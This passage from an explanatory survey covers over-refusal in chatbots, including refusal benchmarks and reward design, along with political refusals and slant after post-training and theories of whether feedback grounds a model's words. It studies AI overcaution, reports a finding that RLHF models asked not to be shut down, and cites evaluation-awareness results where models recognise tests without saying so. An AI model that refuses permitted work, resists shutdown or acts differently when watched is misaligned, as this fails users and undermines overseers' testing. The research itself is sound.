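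The researchers' alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to judge whether the *answer* would be harmful. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a user makes a dual-use request, meaning one that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A complete answer with dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that gives a general overview, explains what it leaves out and suggests a safer route might score 0.6 and 1, for the highest reward of the three, 0.6. If the scores were added instead, the dangerous answer would get a reward of 1, nearly as high as the curt refusal's 1.1.

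To separate the method's effect from other improvements in GPT-5, the researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with the new reward. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Comparing GPT-5 with o3 gave similar results.

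Unsafe answers also became less serious. Among answers to biology prompts that OpenAI's grader marked as unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But in the controlled comparison, the new model gave unsafe answers slightly more often to openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think most of these were minor.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift in post-training from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) adds the penalty that was missing in the Python example. On harmless prompts, it averages the score from a helpfulness reward model with a score from a GPT model that checks whether the answer is a refusal. Providers also run separate classifiers that block certain requests, so some refusals no longer come from the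 chatbot's training.

### Measuring over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 handwritten requests that sound dangerous but aren't, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some are about games or fictional characters, and others ask for definitions or historical facts. To detect models that never refuse anything, it also includes 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones by only a few words, such as asking about killing a person instead of a Python process.

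The table gives the original results on the safe prompts. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the conversation. In a partial refusal, the model declines but also gives some kind of answer.

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
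| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe contexts, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words. Meta dropped the system prompt after this and other criticism. Mistral refused few safe prompts, but it also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts, and the safe prompts it wrongly refused were mostly about the privacy of fictional characters.

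Handwritten tests are small, so *OR-Bench* (2024) introduced an automated way to generate large numbers of prompts that test for needless refusals. It counts a refusal as needless if the model could have given a safe and plausible answer. For example, it would be needless to refuse to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for.

These tests are now too easy for leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on 5,914 benign prompts from over-refusal benchmarks and found that they made few errors on the classic ones. Over-refusal persists in other settings. According to *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take audio input, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries that seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. On average, models refused less when the researchers also described the background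 in writing, so some refusals happened because the models missed the context. Small text models can also refuse harmless requests. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning can block over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks, but shows a 1-billion-parameter Llama model refusing a harmless XSTest question.

A model that refuses few XSTest prompts may still refuse many other harmless ones. OpenAI's model trained on human safety labels refused 4.5% of the XSTest prompts that Mu and colleagues used, but 15.6% of the harmless prompts in their own test.

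Measured refusal rates also depend on how a study defines refusal. Röttger and colleagues counted an answer as a full refusal if it offered only alternatives, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. In the 2026 work on competing rewards, an answer that declines the exact request but offers a useful alternative scores 2 on a five-point severity scale, where 5 is a shutdown that may lecture the user or end the conversation. The judge in *SpecAlign* (2026) looks for a substantive answer and counts evasion as a refusal. As developers train models to redirect users instead of refusing outright, measured refusal rates could fall even if users get the requested answer no more often.

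### What refusal training leaves in place

A model can decline requests without safety training, since people often do so in its pretraining text. OpenAI's helpfulness-only model had no safety data in its post-training, but 69% of its answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations contained nothing forbidden. This is only indirect evidence about refusals by base models, because the model had been through SFT and reinforcement learning, and an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. Mu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone made answers safer than SFT had. They suspect that the model learned politeness from the data, and that politeness tends to accompany safety.

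Much of the effect of safety training seems to be on the first few words of an answer. Once a model has written an apology, a refusal is the natural continuation, so a model can get most of the reward by changing how its answers begin. The results from XSTest fit this explanation. Nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals were the same short sentence. When asked about killing time at the airport, Llama 2 first said that it could not promote harmful activities and then listed pleasant ways to pass the time. *ALTSTEER* also cites work showing that training focused on refusals can change surface behavior more than the safety of the whole answer.

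A model trained to refuse mostly keeps its underlying abilities. When o3 refused one of the two fireworks requests, it had the information, since it gave it in reply to the other. In the HH-RLHF paper, Anthropic researchers asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or only concentrates a model on some of its existing abilities, though they thought the question might be ill-defined. During training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. They noted that this resembles the result of sampling many answers from the original model and keeping the best, which would neither add nor remove skills.

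Teaching a model to reason about a policy may change its behavior more deeply than teaching it to open with an apology. But *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in models trained this way to the base model, so the base model's tendencies can survive this method too.

### Political refusals in Chinese models

The same training can serve a government's purposes. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared political refusals in ten models and found that the average differences between models from different countries depended heavily on which models were included. Experiments within each model were more informative. They varied whether a request concerned China, another country or a fictional one, whether it could help people organize, and whether it favored or opposed the government.

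Models developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than an otherwise identical one about somewhere else. A rule against dangerous content would apply equally to both. Their refusals also depended more on whether people might act together than on which side those people were on, even for peaceful rallies in support of the government. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent any mobilization the state doesn't control, but is hard to explain as simple loyalty to the government.

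The models did not apply this distinction consistently. They could tell criticism from organizing, but they also refused some criticism that had little to do with organizing. They also evaded in different ways in different languages, so counting refusals in one language would miss part of the control. We can't tell from these patterns whether developers put the refusals into their preference data or the models absorbed them from censored text.

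*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes another way to tell censorship from safety: remove the politics from a prompt and see whether the model still refuses. If refusals become less common, the political content was probably responsible. But removing the politics can also remove the danger, for example by turning a threat against an official into a vague complaint. Changing only the country avoids most of this problem. The paper also cites growing evidence that most commercial models censor themselves to some degree, so the question isn't only about China.

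### Whose judgment a refusal expresses

Models trained on Anthropic's first harmlessness data learned refusals that reflected both the crowdworkers' intuitions and the company's rules. Later methods gave developers more control. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on a policy, and do not address how to design it. Bai and colleagues say they chose their roughly ten principles in a fairly ad hoc way and think a larger group should revise them.

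One company's rules can also end up in another developer's model. The policies in *STAR-1* (2025), an open dataset for training reasoning models to think about safety policies, are based partly on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Developers who train a model on it adopt some of those companies' judgments, perhaps without having read their rules.

The law has some influence, since many policies forbid help with crimes, but it doesn't settle most cases. OpenAI's older policy required models to refuse anything that came too close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the newer policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the test is whether an answer would make harm meaningfully easier, so a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate. OpenAI made this change because it judged that its newer models could handle the nuance, not because of a new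 law about car theft. Reviewers who liked the results without seeing the policy provide some outside support for it, but OpenAI recruited them for their record on professional tasks, so they don't represent the public.

A user usually can't tell which of these judgments caused a refusal, and the model's explanation may be wrong. When Röttger and colleagues asked Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the question contained a "harmful and illegal request".

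## Documented shifts in model opinions

Post-training has also changed models' answers about politics and foreign countries, apparently without developers intending it. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model with a finished chatbot, which measures the combined effect of SFT and preference training. Only a few researchers have tested the stages in between.

In an early Anthropic study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues used test questions written by a language model to compare models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF. According to *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), the study found that RLHF made models echo users' opinions, express stronger political views and ask not to be shut down. The political views they expressed on gun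 rights, for example, were typical of the American left.

Comparing models from the same RLHF run is a good way to isolate the effect of preference training, because everything before RLHF is identical. But if the run starts from a base model with no SFT, RLHF also has to teach the model to behave like an assistant, and some of the change in opinions may come from that. Also, a model's stated objection to being shut down doesn't show that it would act to prevent it.

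### Survey answers before and after feedback

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with real survey respondents. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They put these questions to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups, using the formula

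alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. So a model that picks "a fair amount" when everyone else picks "a great deal" scores higher than one that picks "not at all". The researchers averaged the result over all questions, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

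Suppose the public divides 40/30/20/10 over four options from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67, while one that gives each option a 25% probability scores 0.83, even though it favors none of them. A model's score can therefore fall just because its answers have become more concentrated, and base models may score high partly because they spread probability across the options.

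The table shows the scores for some of the groups. Davinci and j1-grande are base models, and the others had further training.

| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Very liberal | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
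| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

The differences within a row are more informative than the drop from one row to another. Davinci matched very conservative and very liberal people about equally well, while text-davinci-003 matched the very liberal better by 0.050. The order of the income groups also reversed, and Santurkar and colleagues found a similar move toward educated respondents. They describe AI21's tuned model as much like the base models, but it also moved slightly toward the very liberal. J1-grande matched the very conservative better by 0.025, and the tuned version matched the very liberal better by 0.004.

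Text-davinci-003 also typically gave one option a probability above 99%, including on whether it approved of Joe Biden, a question on which real Democrats were more divided. When the researchers exaggerated each group's answers so that its most common one dominated, text-davinci-003 resembled these exaggerated versions of liberals and moderates. They write that feedback training pushes a model to "almost embody caricatures" of such groups. On religion, however, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both matched conservatives better. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved the match, but only modestly.

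This comparison does not separate the effects of SFT from those of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's text models went through one or both, and the researchers had to rely on the companies' incomplete descriptions of how they trained their models. They note that even j1-grande may have had some training on instructions.

The narrowing of answers also appears in newer models. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral's Ministral 3 on predicting human views. Post-training reduced the variation in the models' answers, by a factor of 16 in one comparison. It also increased their systematic error, or bias, which rose in absolute terms from 0.017 to 0.092 for the 14-billion-parameter Ministral. The post-trained models were still more accurate when they answered only once, because a base model's answers vary so much. Averaging many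 answers removes the error from this variation but leaves the bias. The comparison covers all of post-training, not preference training alone.

### Dialects, languages and countries

Ryan and colleagues came closer to isolating preference training. They tested four chatbots built on Llama 2 or Mistral, and for three of them they could also test the version from after SFT but before preference optimization. Meta had not released that version of the fourth, Llama 2 Chat.

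In their dialect test, a model read a transcript of two people playing a word-guessing game, with the end removed, and had to guess the secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The base models did about equally badly on all three dialects, guessing correctly 5 to 8% of the time. SFT helped with every dialect, but unequally. In one Mistral model, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Preference optimization had a much smaller effect, and its only significant gain was for American English in one model, Zephyr.

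Results for other languages were better. The developers wanted English-speaking assistants, but reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested, probably because the SFT data contained more non-English text than they intended. About 13% of Tülu 2's SFT data, for example, was in other languages. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English, and its performance fell in six of the nine languages on a second task, which required finding an answer in a passage. Both results concern ability, not opinion, but they show how an SFT dataset can favor some users without anyone planning it.

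For opinions, the researchers used 245 questions that pollsters had asked in seven countries. Before post-training, Llama 2's answers were closer to Nigerian than to American opinion by 2.5 percentage points. Llama 2 Chat's were closer to American opinion by 3.5 points. The margin by which the answers were closer to American than to Jordanian opinion grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and the margin over Chinese opinion grew from 1.4 to 3.1. Their closeness to American opinion relative to German and Australian opinion did not change significantly. The other chatbots followed similar trends, although GPT-4, rather than people, had judged their preference data. Llama 2 Chat's figures reflect SFT and RLHF combined.

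Ryan and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train one of the chatbots, Starling. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score an answer for each of 181 countries. Its ranking correlated at 0.85 to 0.93 with Americans' favorability ratings in two Gallup polls. But Starling's own preferences, measured by the probability it assigned to each answer, correlated poorly with the reward model's and stayed close to those of other Mistral models. The researchers suggest that questions like these didn't come up during training, so the reward model never scored Starling's answers to them. A biased reward model therefore doesn't always produce a biased chatbot, because the effect depends on the prompts used in training.

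Post-training can also make a model favor one country in disputes. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave base and chat versions of seven models short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted *less* justifiably, to filter out habits such as picking the first option. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China, but the chat version favored it at odds of about 18 to 1. The chat version also favored an invented country named Zhaodong over another named Bretherland, so its preference didn't depend only on facts about real countries.

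Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's nationality, but seven is a small sample, and Qwen was the only one to end up clearly favoring China. When Qwen gave a short explanation before choosing, it picked China only about as often as the other country, though the probabilities still leaned slightly toward China. Bladon and Bent can't say whether SFT or RLHF was responsible, or whether the developers intended the change.

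### Whether base models already lean

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chat models 11 political orientation tests, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones, both left of center. Most of the other tests also placed the models left of center, but the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrist.

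Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored near the political center. Randomly chosen answers also score near the center, which makes the base models' result hard to interpret. The base models gave invalid answers 42% of the time, compared with 11% for chat models. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each answer to one of the test options, and agreed with its classification in 93% of a sample of chat model answers but only 56% of a sample from base models. A base model could score near the center because it gives moderate answers, because its left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out, or because its answers are meaningless.

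Rozado's later work, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), again found base models near the center on such tests, but three other methods pointed to a very mild left lean.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) asked base models about 239 policy statements from European voting guides. They presented each statement in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version. The Olmo 3 base model leaned the same way as the models after SFT and DPO. For example, it favored social welfare and environmental protection and opposed restricting migration. Its stances were weaker, and it had no significant stance on two of the eight policy issues.

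The researchers also used language models to classify the political leaning of Olmo's training texts.

| Training stage | Left-leaning texts | Right-leaning texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political texts make up a small part of every dataset, but they are much more one-sided in the post-training data. Olmo's stances after each stage correlated at 0.91 or more with those in that stage's data. These correlations can't show which dataset the lean came from, because they cover only eight issues and all the datasets lean the same way on them. For DPO, the value gap also matters more than the share of left-leaning texts.

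Bladon and Bent conclude that political preferences originate in post-training, while Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model is already established in pretraining. Both could be right, because Bladon and Bent asked about disputes between countries and Ceron and colleagues asked about domestic policy. For example, a model could acquire a view on welfare from web text during pretraining and a view on China from its developer during post-training.

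### Political slant in 2025

The earliest of these models are out of date, and companies now test for political slant themselves. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reports that the worst-scoring of its older models were o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107), and that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias. Neutral prompts caused little bias. Angry liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

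Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and another defending the Republicans'. A model is even-handed if it helps with both to a similar standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to 1,350 such pairs. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

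The choice of grader seems to matter most for Llama 4. When GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about that model. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude, Grok and Llama also ran with their usual system prompts, and Claude's includes an instruction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts. Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably affect the results, so a difference of a few points between companies' models means little.

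A model that writes equally good essays for both parties might still support one of them when a user asks for its view. Anthropic's test of even-handedness included some requests for opinions, but its main score measures whether the two answers in a pair are similar in quality.

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also perceived one in the models of seven of the eight companies. For instance, an Alibaba model's answer was that the US should abolish the death penalty because human life is always valuable, with no mention of deterrence or victims'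 families.

Participants perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company advertises its neutrality. Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral on average. Google also did well in Anthropic's test, but so did xAI's Grok 4, so the two methods gave different results for at least one company. They used different models and questions, and a model can help both sides equally while its answers to ordinary questions still strike readers as liberal.

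Other researchers found a similar slant using different methods. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 political statements, in which every leading model scored left of center and Claude Opus 4 was closest to neutral. All of these tests used finished chatbots, so they don't show which stage of training produced the slant.

### Possible causes of the slant

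The groups that text-davinci-003 matched best resemble OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers, who were mostly young and had degrees. Hardly any labelers were over 65, and the models matched people of that age poorly. Santurkar and colleagues point out these similarities but don't claim that the labelers caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published who rated the data for its commercial models. It is also unclear why a group of mostly non-American labelers would make a model approve of Joe Biden. The models that learned from GPT-4's judgments also moved toward American opinion, so such a shift doesn't require human raters, at least not directly. The best test would be to have different groups rate the same answers, then train otherwise identical models on each group's choices.

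The instructions given to raters could affect a model's opinions whoever the raters are. Rozado suggests that these instructions may contain cultural norms that aren't explicitly political but that a model generalizes to politics. A developer could test this by giving the same raters different guidelines. Guidelines can also push a model toward neutrality. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for showing traits described in writing, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic has not published a comparison with an identical model trained without these traits, so their effect on Claude's score is unknown.

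Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data is a strong candidate explanation, since controlled experiments show that it can quickly set a model's stance. Rozado fine-tuned one version of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 short texts from left-leaning sources and another on about 32,000 from right-leaning sources, and each moved in the intended direction. Many developers have also trained their models on ChatGPT's answers, which could have spread its leanings across the industry. Rozado thinks this is possible, but doubts that every model tested was trained on enough of these answers for this to be the whole explanation. Training a model on the same SFT prompts with different answers would show how much the answers matter.

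Pretraining could also give a model a lean that becomes visible only after it has learned to answer questions. The mild lean in base models fits this explanation. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) also fits, as it found no significant correlation between models' positions on US Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. This is weak evidence, though, particularly if the data contains little about these cases. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that post-training hardly changed which internal states contribute to stereotyped answers in three small models. This shows that post-training can leave a bias from pretraining largely intact, although stereotypes are not policy opinions. Testing the role of pretraining would require varying only its political content.

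Some of the apparent lean, like that of the reward models trained only to recognize true statements, may come from facts that people of one party accept more often. Researchers could check this by scoring factual questions separately from questions about values. Facts are unlikely to explain the slant people saw on the death penalty because, as Hall told Harrison, people may agree on the facts and still disagree about which values matter most.

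### Objections to opinion tests

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) object that users don't normally give chatbots multiple-choice surveys. They show that a model's answers to the Political Compass Test can change with the wording, with how strongly the prompt forces a choice, and when the model can answer freely. For example, a model that picks "agree" when forced to choose may explain both sides to an actual user.

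Rozado accepts that forced choices are artificial but disputes the comparison with a spinning arrow, because the test results consistently leaned the same way. Each model's scores typically varied by only about 8% between attempts, even though the text around the questions changed at random. This shows that the average is stable, but not that a model would answer a particular question the same way each time, or if the question itself were reworded.

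A stable average can also hide extreme positions. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. They found that a small overall lean often resulted from extreme positions on different topics that cancelled out. A user who asks about one of these topics gets the extreme position, even if the model's overall score is near the center.

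Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites British government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. In Anthropic's audit of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

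These tests looked for unsafe behavior, not political opinions, but a political questionnaire is easy to recognize, and a model trained to be even-handed might answer more carefully when it detects one. Studying real conversations avoids this problem. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias, but most people ask about other things, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in answers to political questions. The percentage of political answers that show bias would be more useful.

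The evidence that chatbots from 2023 to 2025 leaned left holds up fairly well against these objections, because ordinary readers also saw the lean in freely written answers. The lean varied between companies, and results from 2025 may not apply to the models that have since replaced those tested. The loss of variety after post-training also appears in several model families, though mostly in tests with fixed answer options. The evidence that base models are neutral is much weaker, because it comes from the answers that are hardest to interpret.

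There is also little evidence that preference training in particular caused the lean. Perez and colleagues found that models' political views changed with the amount of RLHF, so it can have this effect. But most of the other comparisons include SFT, and in the dialect test, where Ryan and colleagues could separate the two stages, SFT accounted for most of the effect.

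## Whether human feedback connects a model's words to the world

A chatbot can say that twelve people walked on the Moon during the Apollo program. A well-trained parrot could say the same sentence, but few people would say that the parrot was talking about the Moon. Preference training might give the chatbot's words a connection to the Moon that the parrot's words lack, because raters can reward an answer for being true, whereas pretraining only rewards a model for predicting what somebody wrote.

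### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad compared a computer that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner can look up a word, then every word in its definition, without ever finding out which one means "horse". The computer's symbols seem meaningful only because people read meaning into them. Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself, and proposed linking symbols to perception. Later work by Harnad's group found that not every word needs its own link, because someone who knew about 1,000 words from experience could learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions. A model trained only on text lacks that initial set of words learned from experience.

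In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one islander. It has never seen anything on land. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would manage small talk but fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult.

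Language models now give plausible answers to many questions of this kind. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, first posted in 2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore use an octopus so clever that the islanders never notice the switch. They ask whether "coconut" in its messages is about coconuts. For language models, they call this the vector grounding problem, because a network represents tokens as vectors, which are long lists of numbers.

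### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five connections that researchers call grounding. The table applies each to a system's internal representation of the word "dog".

| Kind of grounding | What "dog" is connected to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own images, sounds or movements involving dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
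| Communicative | The other speaker's use of "dog", so that both mean the same thing |
| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. If a system links "dog" to a stored image of a dog, we still have to explain what makes the image about dogs. (They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences people draw with them.) For the same reason, they think that Harnad's link to perception isn't enough and that a model can refer to things without a camera or a body.

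Coelho Mollo and Millière also stress that a system can have internal states about the world without understanding anything or being conscious. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

### Content from a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what an internal state is about by what it is *for*. The state must carry information about something, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. That isn't enough because, as Cojocariu points out in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), nobody thinks that tree rings have content. The state must also exist because carrying that information was useful.

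The standard example is a frog. Certain cells in its visual system fire when a fly passes, and the frog's tongue shoots out. Ancestors whose cells did this reliably caught more flies and left more offspring, so the cells now have the function of indicating flies, much as hearts have the function of pumping blood. Having a function makes error possible. If the cells fire at a pellet, they misrepresent it as food, whereas a tree ring can't be wrong because it has no such function. Functions can also come from learning, which selects responses within one animal's lifetime.

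A language model meets the first condition fairly easily. People who had seen fires and dogs wrote much of its training text, so the patterns in the text carry information about fires and dogs. The connection is indirect, but so are many of ours. Most of us learned the term "enriched uranium" from other people and have never been near any, yet we can talk about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining measures only how well a model predicts text. If a web page claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model does well in pretraining by predicting that claim. But when a developer fine-tunes the model to be accurate, training should favor a correction over the claim, because the wall is not visible from the Moon. Internal states that help the model give true answers persist because of the information they carry about the world. According to Coelho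 Mollo and Millière, this gives those states the function of carrying that information. They add that helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world, since a cake recipe is helpful only if the cake rises. The argument applies to DPO as well as RLHF, and perhaps to supervised fine-tuning.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that feedback is a marginal part of training and not why language models are impressive, so it would be odd if feedback determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content, since simple animals have states with content and an impressive machine might have none. Their reply seems right. Natural selection doesn't create the mutations it preserves, and feedback could likewise give a function to a state that pretraining had already produced.

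They now also suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough, especially where the text follows strict rules. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, developed internal states that represent each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed one of these states, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Tracking the board helped the model predict moves because the board determines which moves are legal. Ordinary text has no such rules, so accuracy feedback remains their most straightforward case.

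### Does the history matter?

If content depends on a model's history, two identical models can differ in content. Suppose one model goes through pretraining and feedback, and another reaches exactly the same parameters by coincidence through pretraining alone. They would always give the same answers, and no examination of the finished models could tell them apart, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the second would lack whatever content the first owes to feedback.

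*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes defining functions by people's current purposes instead. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if training only rewarded it for predicting text. A component inside the network has the function of carrying information about something if carrying that information helps the chatbot perform its function. Nobody needs to know that the component exists. For example, the ancient Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and some of its minerals served this purpose by forming tiny plates that resist fractures, which no Roman could have known. This approach suits researchers who look inside a model to predict how it will fail, because they care about what its parts do now.

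On this view, feedback can make a model better at its job but isn't needed to give its states content. The drawback is that content again depends on people. Harnad wanted to know how meaning could belong to the system itself, but on this view an unchanged network would lose its content if nobody had a use for the network.

Another objection is that selection gives content to too many systems. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post about their paper, Wojciech Kryszak notes that engineers also tune the internal states of ordinary industrial controllers until those states guide successful behavior. The theory may well imply that some of these controllers represent temperatures or speeds. That is acceptable if content requires so little, but then even a complete success for the theory would tell us little about whether chatbots understand what they write.

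### Accurate or merely approved

Raters can only reward what seems true to them, so the internal states that survive training might have the function of winning approval. Suppose raters compare a true answer with a false one 1,000 times and choose the true one 900 times. An internal state that tracks the truth would match their choice 900 times, while one that tracks their beliefs could match it all 1,000 times.

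The effect of training depends on whether the 100 mistakes follow a pattern. If they are random, nothing in the answers predicts them, and the model can't do better than to track the truth. If they follow a pattern, such as a common misconception or a preference for confident prose, training favors a state that tracks the raters' beliefs. Raters sometimes prefer wrong answers for reasons like these. A few systematic mistakes could therefore do more than many random ones to make the model track approval instead of accuracy.

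Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, in reply to a related worry, that a state can have the function of being accurate even if the model often makes things up, because the function depends on what training selected the state for, not on how often it succeeds. There are many such cases in biology. For example, an animal may flee from a hundred harmless noises because missing one predator would be fatal. But this reply assumes that accuracy is the standard. When a model repeats a misconception that its raters share, it has made an error if the state's function is accuracy, but has succeeded if the function is approval. We can't determine which function the state has from the frequency of errors.

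A better defense is that a state can have both functions by performing one through the other. A heart helps an animal survive by pumping blood, and a state might win approval by being accurate. This is plausible for questions that raters can easily check, such as the capital of Australia, but less so for a model's estimate of what a user wants to hear, which could win approval whether or not the resulting answer is true. Different states in the same model could then have different functions, and there would be no single answer to whether the model is grounded.

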